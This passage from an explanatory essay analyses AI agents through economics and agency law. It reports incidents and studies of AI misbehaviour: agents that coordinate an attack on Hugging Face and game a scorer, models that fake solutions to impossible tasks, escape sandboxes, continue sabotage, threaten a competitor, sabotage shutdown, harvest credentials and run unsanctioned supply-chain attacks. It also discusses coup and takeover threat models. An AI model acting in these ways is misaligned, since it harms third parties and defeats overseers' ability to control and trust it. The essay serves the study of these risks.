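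Early on 12 July, most of the agents on the board abruptly stopped, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by then.

OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the test conditions. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company also concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed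 to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### How much came from being copies?

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attackers were instances of the research model and the other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of their behaviour seems to come from a shared disposition. Agents repeatedly had the same idea without copying one another. For example, the agent that started the main board didn't know others had set up a different one five hours earlier, and OpenAI researchers said the company's models had been improvising such boards since at least May. Agents also understood one another's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because the same or a very similar model had written them.

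The agents also influenced one another, as people do when they follow their peers into wrongdoing, so we can't infer from their near-unanimity what 700 copies would have done separately. After one agent showed that the attack worked, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the board within hours. Investigators classified the reasons of 100 agents and found that a quarter were following an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work. One researcher noted that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

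The agents' behavior also depended on their situation. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never appeared on the board, although many presumably ran on the same model. Those that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. A company that tested the model only on tasks it could solve might have concluded that every copy was safe.

These agents cooperated easily, which is perhaps the sharpest contrast with human fraud. Human accomplices usually want a share of the money, and each new one might reveal the fraud. The agents freely shared their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. But one that had promised to do this tried to put it off for two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

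The agents overwrote one another's work, raised false alarms and, in at least one case, mistakenly posted under another's name. In response, they invented rules, such as a right of veto and a way of signing messages to prove who sent them. The investigators believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. None of the copies had a more harmful goal than it would have had alone, so at least some of the extra harm came from their number and their ability to work together.

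The investigators couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had given malicious code an innocent description. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. An organisation that uses the same model to do work and to check it takes the same risk.

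### When well-behaved agents form a team

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had trouble with their task and found one another by accident. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* tests a more ordinary arrangement, in which a company deliberately builds a team from copies of one model and gives each copy a job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, compared such teams with a single copy of the same model on 12 tasks.

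In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits. Each of these tasks was based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. Team members had roles such as research director or cost analyst and communicated by email. The other two were software tasks. In one, the system had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, and false stories attracted more. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

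With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, the teams achieved more of the business goal on average than single agents but scored lower on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, an AI grader scored ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, partly because they more often refused the work, which earned a perfect ethics score. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals.

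An AI grader might give higher scores just for cautious language, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals by what each would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI grader. The human ratings support the finding, though the gap was somewhat smaller and the raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics.

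After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each agent thinks about. An agent responsible for the whole proposal tended to raise ethical concerns, while one that only had to search the web or project revenues did not. In the news task, single agents usually added explicit safeguards against false stories, but teams almost never did.

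The other explanation is that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a way of testing the system that maximised misinformation. Its reviewer approved this, despite having written a more balanced program itself. The copies noticed different things because they had different jobs, but the team was arranged so that one agent's objection didn't stop the others.

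The effect varied a lot between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, though both single agents and teams behaved better than before. The teams' business advantage in the consultancy tasks also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06, so much of that advantage may have come from proposals that a single agent wouldn't write. Shen and colleagues mostly found no gap for two OpenAI models. One scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other was bad at working in a team.

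The experiment therefore shows that even if a single copy behaves well, a team of copies may not, so developers need to test both. It doesn't show that teams generally behave worse. The researchers tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, and the results did not depend strongly on who reported to whom.

A company could restore some variety by mixing models from different developers. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents built on different models may have complementary skills and different safety standards. It also warns that systems of many agents are sensitive to defective components, so adding more models increases the chance of including a bad one. The models may also be less varied than they look, since developers train them on much of the same text. Having a second model involved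 didn't stop the Hugging Face attack, though both models came from OpenAI.

### Who carries out dishonest instructions?

Unlike the principals discussed so far, some principals are dishonest, and an agent that refuses to cheat for them protects other people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared human and AI agents in this position. People delegated tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting a die roll when a higher number earned more money.

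The language models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. Adding rules against cheating made the models follow dishonest instructions less often, but usually didn't stop them altogether.

The stakes were small, and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a system from late 2026 would help with a serious crime. Shen and colleagues' single agents sometimes refused to write a harmful business proposal. But the comparison suggests that a dishonest manager can't assume people will obey, and that an AI system may not resist as people do unless its developer trains it to.

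### Taking power without helpers

This matters most when the instructions are to seize power, because human soldiers and officials can refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of the coup against Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Past seizures of power needed many people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this safeguard, because a leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would no longer have to persuade anyone. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with openly loyal AI systems. Somebody at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that governments and armies then adopt. Or a small group could keep the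 most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than its opponents.

This concern is mainly about people who use AI to take power, but the same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI system that acts for itself, if it can run enough copies to do without human helpers. In a small example, the Hugging Face agents broke into a company without persuading anyone to help, though they weren't seeking political power and people could still shut them out.

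The danger is less immediate because governments still depend on people for physical force. Armies would have to hand over a great deal of their work to AI before a plotter could do without soldiers. But the argument concerns what happens as they hand it over, and people might not see the danger in time, because each replacement of people with AI might look like an ordinary cost saving.

Human refusal was never very reliable, as the many successful coups show. A plotter doesn't need everyone's help and can approach only the officers most likely to agree. AI would therefore remove a safeguard that was already imperfect.

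Rival AI systems might also keep one another in check, as rival armed forces do, but only if they had different loyalties and similar capabilities. Secret loyalty to a common controller or exclusive access to more capable systems would undermine these conditions.

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train systems not to assist with coups and check them for hidden loyalties. If this worked, a plotter would be worse off than with a human army, because every copy would refuse the same order and there would be no willing minority to recruit. But the protection would then depend on a single piece of training, and anyone able to change it in secret could make all the copies comply at once.

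## Can pay, competition and the law discipline an AI agent?

Developers try to change what AI systems want. Employers can seldom do that with their staff, so they try to make sure that staff would lose more than they gain from misconduct.

One way is to pay more than the market rate, which economists call an efficiency wage. Suppose an employee could gain $6,000 by cheating, and her employer has a one-in-five chance of catching and dismissing her. At the market rate, dismissal costs her little, because she can find a similar job. If she earns a premium of *p* a year above that rate and expects to stay five more years, dismissal costs her 5*p*, and she does better to stay honest when

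0.2 × 5*p* ≥ 6,000, so *p* ≥ 6,000.

If the chance of catching her were one in fifty, the premium would have to be $60,000. High pay therefore can't replace monitoring, and an agent skilled enough to avoid detection is expensive to keep honest.

Career concerns work in a similar way, except that the premium comes from future employers. They deter misconduct only if those employers learn about it and the agent has enough of a career left to care. Prosecution adds fines and prison, which deter people who have savings or value their freedom. All these methods work only if the agent wants something it can lose, and an authority can detect misconduct and take that thing away.

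### What could an AI system lose?

Kolt argues that employers can't readily apply incentive pay to AI agents, because such pay relies on self-interest, which these agents arguably lack. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who think that robots don't necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to. On this view, a fine deters a system only if a developer has included the cost of the fine in the system's objective.

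The "reward" in reinforcement learning is more like teaching than pay. It changes the system during training, and a finished model usually receives no reward for its work.

AI systems may still behave as if they wanted things. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models made choices much like those economic theory predicts for someone with consistent preferences. They also cite work that disputes whether these preferences are stable or whether anyone can steer them. Stability matters because an employer who offers a bonus needs to know that the agent will still want it when a temptation arises. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

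Carlier and Davidson suggested computing power as a substitute for money. AI systems need it to run, so in an economic model it could stand in for wages, and an agent's rent would be extra computing power to use for its own purposes. This would work only if a system has purposes of its own and lasts long enough to pursue them, and Carlier and Davidson note that some systems will be switched off after each run. It would also be risky, because extra computing power may well make a system better at deceiving its employer, whereas a salesperson who spends her bonus on a holiday gains no such ability.

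Kolt warns that building a concern for money or freedom into an AI agent could backfire. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program with a concern for its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. A system that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, and some researchers expect this tendency to arise even if nobody designs it. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Threatening some systems with dismissal might therefore provoke them instead of deterring them.

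A copy of a model usually has no career to protect, since it stops when its task ends and the next copy may remember nothing. A system with long-term goals might behave well in tests because it cares whether its developer releases it. But it would lose that reason to behave well after release, much as a person's career concerns fade near retirement.

### Who would enforce the agreement?

The threat of a loss does little to deter an agent if nobody can impose it. Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions. This objection also applies to economists' models, most of which assume that courts will enforce any contract the parties sign. We can therefore learn little from them about an AI system that could evade or overpower the courts.

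People mostly give AI systems their tasks through training and instructions. If training produces goals that the developer didn't intend, somebody has to intervene. Otherwise, one could argue that the training and instructions work as a self-enforcing contract, because a system acts on whatever goals it has.

Carlier and Davidson replied to Armstrong that people could use powerful AI systems to enforce agreements with other AI systems. They also gave an argument they credit to Ben Garfinkel. If people couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, they would promptly realise this and stop using the systems, so we should expect agreements to be enforceable wherever people still use AI. They accept that enforcement would fail if AI systems became too powerful for people and their institutions to punish, for example after a very rapid advance in capability.

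Using AI to enforce agreements has the same problem as using it to monitor other AI. A copy of the offending model may share its faults, and a weaker model may not detect the breach.

The claim that people would stop using unreliable AI is convincing for small, frequent breaches. If a purchasing agent overspends on one order in ten, its owner will find out within weeks and replace it. But the claim fails if the first serious breach does irreversible damage, or if the agent keeps its agreements until it is strong enough to break them safely. It also fails when shutting the agent down would cause large losses, a problem Kolt points out. This might happen in a hospital that relies on an AI system for its records, rotas and prescriptions.

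### Can prices restrain a misaligned agent?

Competition might restrain AI agents without anyone enforcing an agreement. Pinter (2026) uses an economic model to examine this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views are Pinter's own.

In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing the software the firm wanted. It chooses *b* to maximise

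*m* × profit + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The second term is the agent's proxy score. ψ is the weight the agent gives this score, so it represents misalignment, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the gains from diversion shrink. *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that would hit all firms at once. The agent diverts capacity until the profit lost by diverting a little more equals the gain in its score. The owner understands this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

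If AI agents throughout the economy cut their useful work by half, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws the agents back towards it.

In Pinter's main example, wages fall by 13%, and the profit from one more unit of useful work rises by 74%. It would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, because useful work has become scarcer. So the fall in wages adds only modestly to the restraint in this case, and does so at workers' expense. An agent that cared only about the proxy would ignore prices, so the restraint also requires an agent that cares about its firm's profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing power.

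In the model, the agents share the risk of a disaster, which becomes more likely the more they divert in total. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reminder that an agent's unauthorised actions can affect systems outside its own firm. A disaster reduces profits but not proxy scores, since a coding agent can earn credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses its income later. So when other agents divert more, useful work becomes less attractive relative to the proxy. This effect would vanish if a disaster reduced scores and profits by the same proportion.

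Because of this effect, the same agents can end up in very different situations depending on how much diversion they expect, and either expectation can prove correct. If they expect little, they expect profits to survive, so useful work is worth doing. If they expect a lot, they think profits will probably be lost anyway, so they pursue the proxy and make the disaster likely.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
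|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |

The agents have the same goals in both columns. A third equilibrium, with about 35% diverted, is unstable because a small error in expectations would lead away from it. The example is deliberately extreme, since a disaster destroys 99% of output.

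When agents in the model gain capacity (a form of scale) but keep the same goals, harm grows much faster than work, and then jumps. Starting from low diversion, 5% more capacity increases the amount diverted by about 40% and raises the chance of disaster from 14% to 19%. With about 20% more capacity, the low-diversion outcome no longer exists, and agents divert over 90% of their capacity. These results are not a forecast, because the model's values were chosen to show that two stable outcomes are possible.

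Firms in the model install too much AI capacity. Each firm is too small to noticeably affect wages or the chance of disaster, so it ignores its own effect on both. When all firms expand together, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any firm expected. This makes a disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

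The result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose consumers need both software and devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. The agents that write software then earn more from useful work and may divert less. In a numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity improves welfare if it applies to one industry, reduces welfare if it applies to the other, and improves welfare if it applies to both. The reversal disappears if consumers can easily replace one good with the other.

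In Pinter's model, firms can also pay to verify their agents' work. Moving a little spending from new capacity to verification makes people better off. Spending more on verification without cutting capacity might not, because when all firms verify more, useful output expands, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable again.

If one AI provider controlled the agents at many firms, it would take into account both the risk that diversion creates for all its clients, which favours useful work, and the fact that diversion lowers their wage bills, which favours the proxy. Either effect could be stronger.

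The model doesn't establish how large any of these effects are in reality, because its main parameters are guesses about an imaginary group of software firms. Pinter obtained them by asking four language models, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that only one outcome is possible. The low diversion is also largely built into the inputs, because most of the language models directly estimated how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk.

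Hadfield and Koh describe a bleaker model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. Some machines tend to multiply faster than others, and nobody can perfectly tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the fast-multiplying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. Competition in this model changes which goals are common, whereas Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed. Prices might therefore restrain a given agent even while competition makes worse agents more common.

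### Harm to outsiders

An agent can serve its principal well and still harm other people. Kolt's example is an AI agent that runs an online shop and buys products that severely damage the environment. The shop's owner may be happy with the results.

The usual legal remedy is to make the owner pay for the harm an AI agent causes. This doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about money, because the owner does. Like a program, a company can't go to prison, but fines and damages affect the people who own and run it. An owner who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent, restrict it or do without it.

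However, an owner can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $200 million could earn an extra $5 million a year by using an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society would be much better off if the company didn't use the agent. But the company can lose at most $200 million, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it uses the agent.

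This limit matters more as agents become more capable. While the possible damage is below $200 million, a more dangerous agent is also more expensive for its owner. Above that amount, an agent's greater reach can increase the damage to outsiders a hundredfold without costing the owner more, so the owner has no more reason to prevent it.

Competition makes this worse. In the example, the company would accept an annual risk of disaster of up to 2.5%, at which its expected loss equals the $5 million gain. If its rivals used the agent and refusing to use it would cost the company $10 million in lost business, using the agent would be worth $15 million, and the company would accept a risk of up to 7.5%. Each company may be making a sensible choice for its shareholders even if everybody would prefer that none of them used the agent. For the same reason, people might keep using AI systems that they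 can't hold to their agreements.

Governments could require owners to buy insurance, so that the premium reflected the full expected damage. That would help with moderately large accidents. But insurers also have limited funds, and they have little basis for pricing a disaster that has never happened. In the very worst cases, liability would not deter anyone who expected the courts not to survive, just as a ruler's threat of punishment does not deter a traitor who expects to succeed.

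Agency law also sets standards for agents' behavior. Kolt draws mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law. An agent must act within its authority and interpret its instructions reasonably. It must tell the principal important facts. It must also be loyal, so it may not, for example, help the principal's competitors or use confidential information for its own ends. It may appoint another agent to help only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal.

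Kolt suggests adapting these duties for AI agents through design and regulation. An agent might have to tell its user about conflicts of interest, or regulators might presume it disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user. But a duty to disclose information is hard to apply when researchers can't reliably establish what information an AI system has. Kolt concedes that translating loyalty into rules for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem.

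The duties also can't bind an AI system directly under current law, because the *Restatement* allows only people, organisations and other entities with legal capacity to be agents. Loyalty to the user doesn't protect outsiders either. Kolt worries that perfectly loyal agents would embolden malicious users. He wants AI agents to serve a wider range of interests, but leaves open how to settle conflicts between those interests.

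### Should AI systems have economic rights?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should have the legal capacity to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. Their aim is to protect people, not to improve the welfare of AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein argue that without such rights, people and misaligned AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to disable the other first, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Trade could change this by giving both sides something to lose from conflict.

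Suppose an AI system would gain 150 by winning a conflict with people and nothing by losing. If it can't own anything, it gains nothing from peace, so it does better to start a conflict if it has any chance of winning. If it can own property and expects to earn 100 from trade, it does better to keep the peace unless its chance of winning is above two thirds. A system with its own property could also pay damages to people it harmed.

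The same example shows that rights would restrain a system that might well lose a conflict, but not one that was almost certain to win. Rights could also help a system become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on computing power. AI systems could then collectively grow rich, as Christiano fears, and do so legally. Oliver's objection also applies, because a system with its own property to protect has a conflict of interest with anyone it works for.

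An AI system also has reason to trade with people only while they have something to sell that it can't produce more cheaply or simply take. Carlier and Davidson raised this problem for agreements that hold because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. They doubted that such agreements would restrain AI systems too powerful for the police or the army to control, because such a system could copy itself to do the work or force people to do it.

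## Have more capable AI systems failed more often, or more seriously?

A company can count how often an AI system did something it shouldn't have. The count doesn't show whether a newer system is safer than the one it replaced, because failures can become rarer and more damaging at the same time. Expected harm per task is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = (chance of a harmful attempt) × (chance that the attempt succeeds) × (damage if it succeeds).

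Suppose an older system attempts something harmful, whether a reckless shortcut or deliberate sabotage, in one task in 1,000. Half its attempts succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage, so its expected harm is $5 per task. A newer system makes a tenth as many attempts and succeeds just as often, but each success does fifty times as much damage, so its expected harm is $25 per task. Yet a customer who tried the newer system on 1,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm, compared with 61% for the older one, and might well conclude that the newer one was safer.

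The number of attempts and their success rate can also change together. A vizier who judges the odds well attempts treason less often, and a larger share of his attempts succeed. Anthropic looked for this pattern in Claude Mythos Preview by giving the model secret side tasks and telling it to attempt only those it was confident of completing unnoticed. In one set of tests, it attempted a single task and went unnoticed about 35% of the time, much more often than without the instruction. In a second set, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't reliably choose which tasks to attempt.

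### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, on nearly every dimension it could measure. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places.

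Anthropic gave three reasons for the higher risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Its methods are often hard for an ordinary user to follow, which makes casual supervision less effective. And because it usually does well, people give it more access and watch it less.

The analogy fits the last reason better than the first. A seasoned guide is safer than a less experienced one on the same climb, and the extra danger comes from her clients choosing harder climbs. They presumably think those climbs are worth the risk, and a firm may likewise gain overall from giving a better employee more responsibility. The first reason applies even when the task and the permissions stay the same.

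Anthropic's tests support the claim of better behaviour. In one simulation, models had to finish a difficult task under time pressure with nobody to ask for guidance, and the obvious ways to finish were destructive. Mythos Preview took destructive action 0.3% of the time, significantly less often than earlier models. Anthropic also set models impossible tasks, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist, and counted how often they faked a solution instead of reporting the problem. The table shows the rates given in *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the system card. The last column shows how much more harm each faked solution would have to do, on average, to cancel out the improvement.

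| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase in harm that would cancel the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | 1.2 times |
| Coding, with a warning not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% | 1.9 times |
| Using a desktop computer | 24.0% | 13.3% | 1.8 times |
| Using a desktop computer, with a warning | 31.6% | 3.8% | 8.3 times |

In three of the four cases, harm per failure would only have to double to outweigh the better behaviour. But nothing real was at stake in these tests, so they don't show whether harm per failure rose that much.

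The evidence on success is clearer. Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. On a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, the score rose from 67% to 83%. Mythos Preview was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated networks had weak defences, however. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Ordinary security could therefore still stop many attempts.

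Damage is the hardest of the three to estimate, and the evidence is mostly individual incidents. A tester told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. A less capable model would probably have failed to escape. Another early version used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too accurate.

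Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. The rate of incidents increased even though the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor in comparable tests. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to somewhat worse behaviour in the early versions.

In two outside tests, however, Mythos Preview behaved worse than older Claude models. One tester started models partway through an AI research task whose earlier steps contained small acts of sabotage. The later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When the models continued it, Mythos Preview's output did not match its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The other tester, Andon Labs, ran a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses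 in which only the most profitable would survive. An early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older Claude models in the contest did anything like this.

Both situations were artificial, and a model that never starts sabotaging research would never be in a position to continue. But a difference in goals would matter most in such situations. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the model looks highly aligned for a language model, but warns that looking aligned may not be the same as being aligned.

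### How Anthropic's risk ratings have changed

Anthropic bases its overall risk rating on how likely a model is to attempt a seriously harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It was moderately confident that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six kinds of harm it considered, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to an outside server. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic added that a much more capable model with similar tendencies would probably get a higher rating, so its precautions would have to improve faster to keep the risk low.

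Anthropic's next models came fairly close to that situation. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved about as well as Mythos Preview on most measures of alignment. It then judged Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to be roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Behaviour had stopped improving steadily, at least on these tests, while capabilities kept growing.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not measured a rise in harmful attempts or damage, so the higher rating reflects less confidence in the evidence.

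Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which explains the new rating, concludes that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, low ratings for earlier models would be a poor guide to the next one.

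These are a company's ratings of its own products, and labels such as "low" can't go into the formula at the start of this section. The ratings also concern catastrophe, so a model could cause many ordinary accidents without changing its rating. But Anthropic has little commercial reason to raise a risk rating, so the increase is more believable than a cut would have been.

OpenAI also assesses its own models. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, resigned over what he saw as a lack of care across the industry (Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His resignation is a reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't show that any figure in those reports is wrong.

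### Comparing models on the same test

In one set of AISI tests, five models working under the same rules had to find hidden text inside simulated computer systems by a prescribed route. All five sometimes took forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

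With 475 runs, chance could easily move a rate by three percentage points in either direction. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the rates for the three generations of OpenAI models are statistically indistinguishable. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but it may reflect which company built each model as much as how capable each one is.

A later simulation suggests that one kind of failure, the unsanctioned supply-chain attack, has become more common. Such an attack gets into people's systems by tampering with software they rely on. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software. The Next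 Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A completed attack requires both an attempt and a success, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the difference came from Astra's greater willingness to attack and how much from its greater skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate set of hacking tests, in which Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges and Sol at 14%. Astra's success rate was 4.5 times Sol's, close to the ratio of 4.6 between their completed supply-chain attacks. If the tasks were similarly hard, greater skill could account for almost the whole increase, even if Astra tried no more often than Sol. But the tasks were different, and AISI's description of more frequent activity suggests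 that attempts may have risen as well.

OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of its evidence is the comparison on replayed Codex tasks, in which the monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol. However, Socket lists cases in which Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages, altered a script to get around a production safeguard, and created user accounts directly in a database. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

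OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be right, because they cover different kinds of work. Most of OpenAI's replayed tasks were ordinary programming, which may rarely give a well-trained model a reason to break a rule. AISI's simulation involved hacking, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring supplement the model's own alignment. AISI's figures are therefore better evidence about the model itself than about the harm it would do with all those protections in place. But a principal who relies on Astra's good record in ordinary work could be badly wrong about how it behaves when its task is to carry out an attack.

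### Random errors and consistent ones

An AI system can fail like a careless employee, whose mistakes serve no common goal, or like a disloyal one, whose wrongdoing serves the same goal each time. In the second case, one act can prepare for the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common as models grow and tasks get longer.

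They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around their average:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model writes a program many times and each version passes or fails the same test. If every version fails, the error is entirely consistent and error-incoherence is 0. If half fail, bias² and variance are both 0.25, so error-incoherence is 0.5.

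Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software. In every case, the random share of the models' errors grew as they spent longer reasoning or acting. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more random than the shorter ones, even though both were about equally successful.

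The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the randomness of errors stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, which trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum, errors became mostly random as the models grew. In a survey, people judged more intelligent animals, organisations, humans and AI models to be less coherent, but the survey measured only people's impressions.

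Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, some standard precautions would work well. For example, if a system is wrong at random 10% of the time, taking the majority answer from three independent runs cuts the error rate to 2.8%. But if it is always wrong about the same tenth of the questions, the majority is wrong just as often as a single run. The researchers found that combining several attempts made errors less random, but this method can't reverse actions such as deleting a database.

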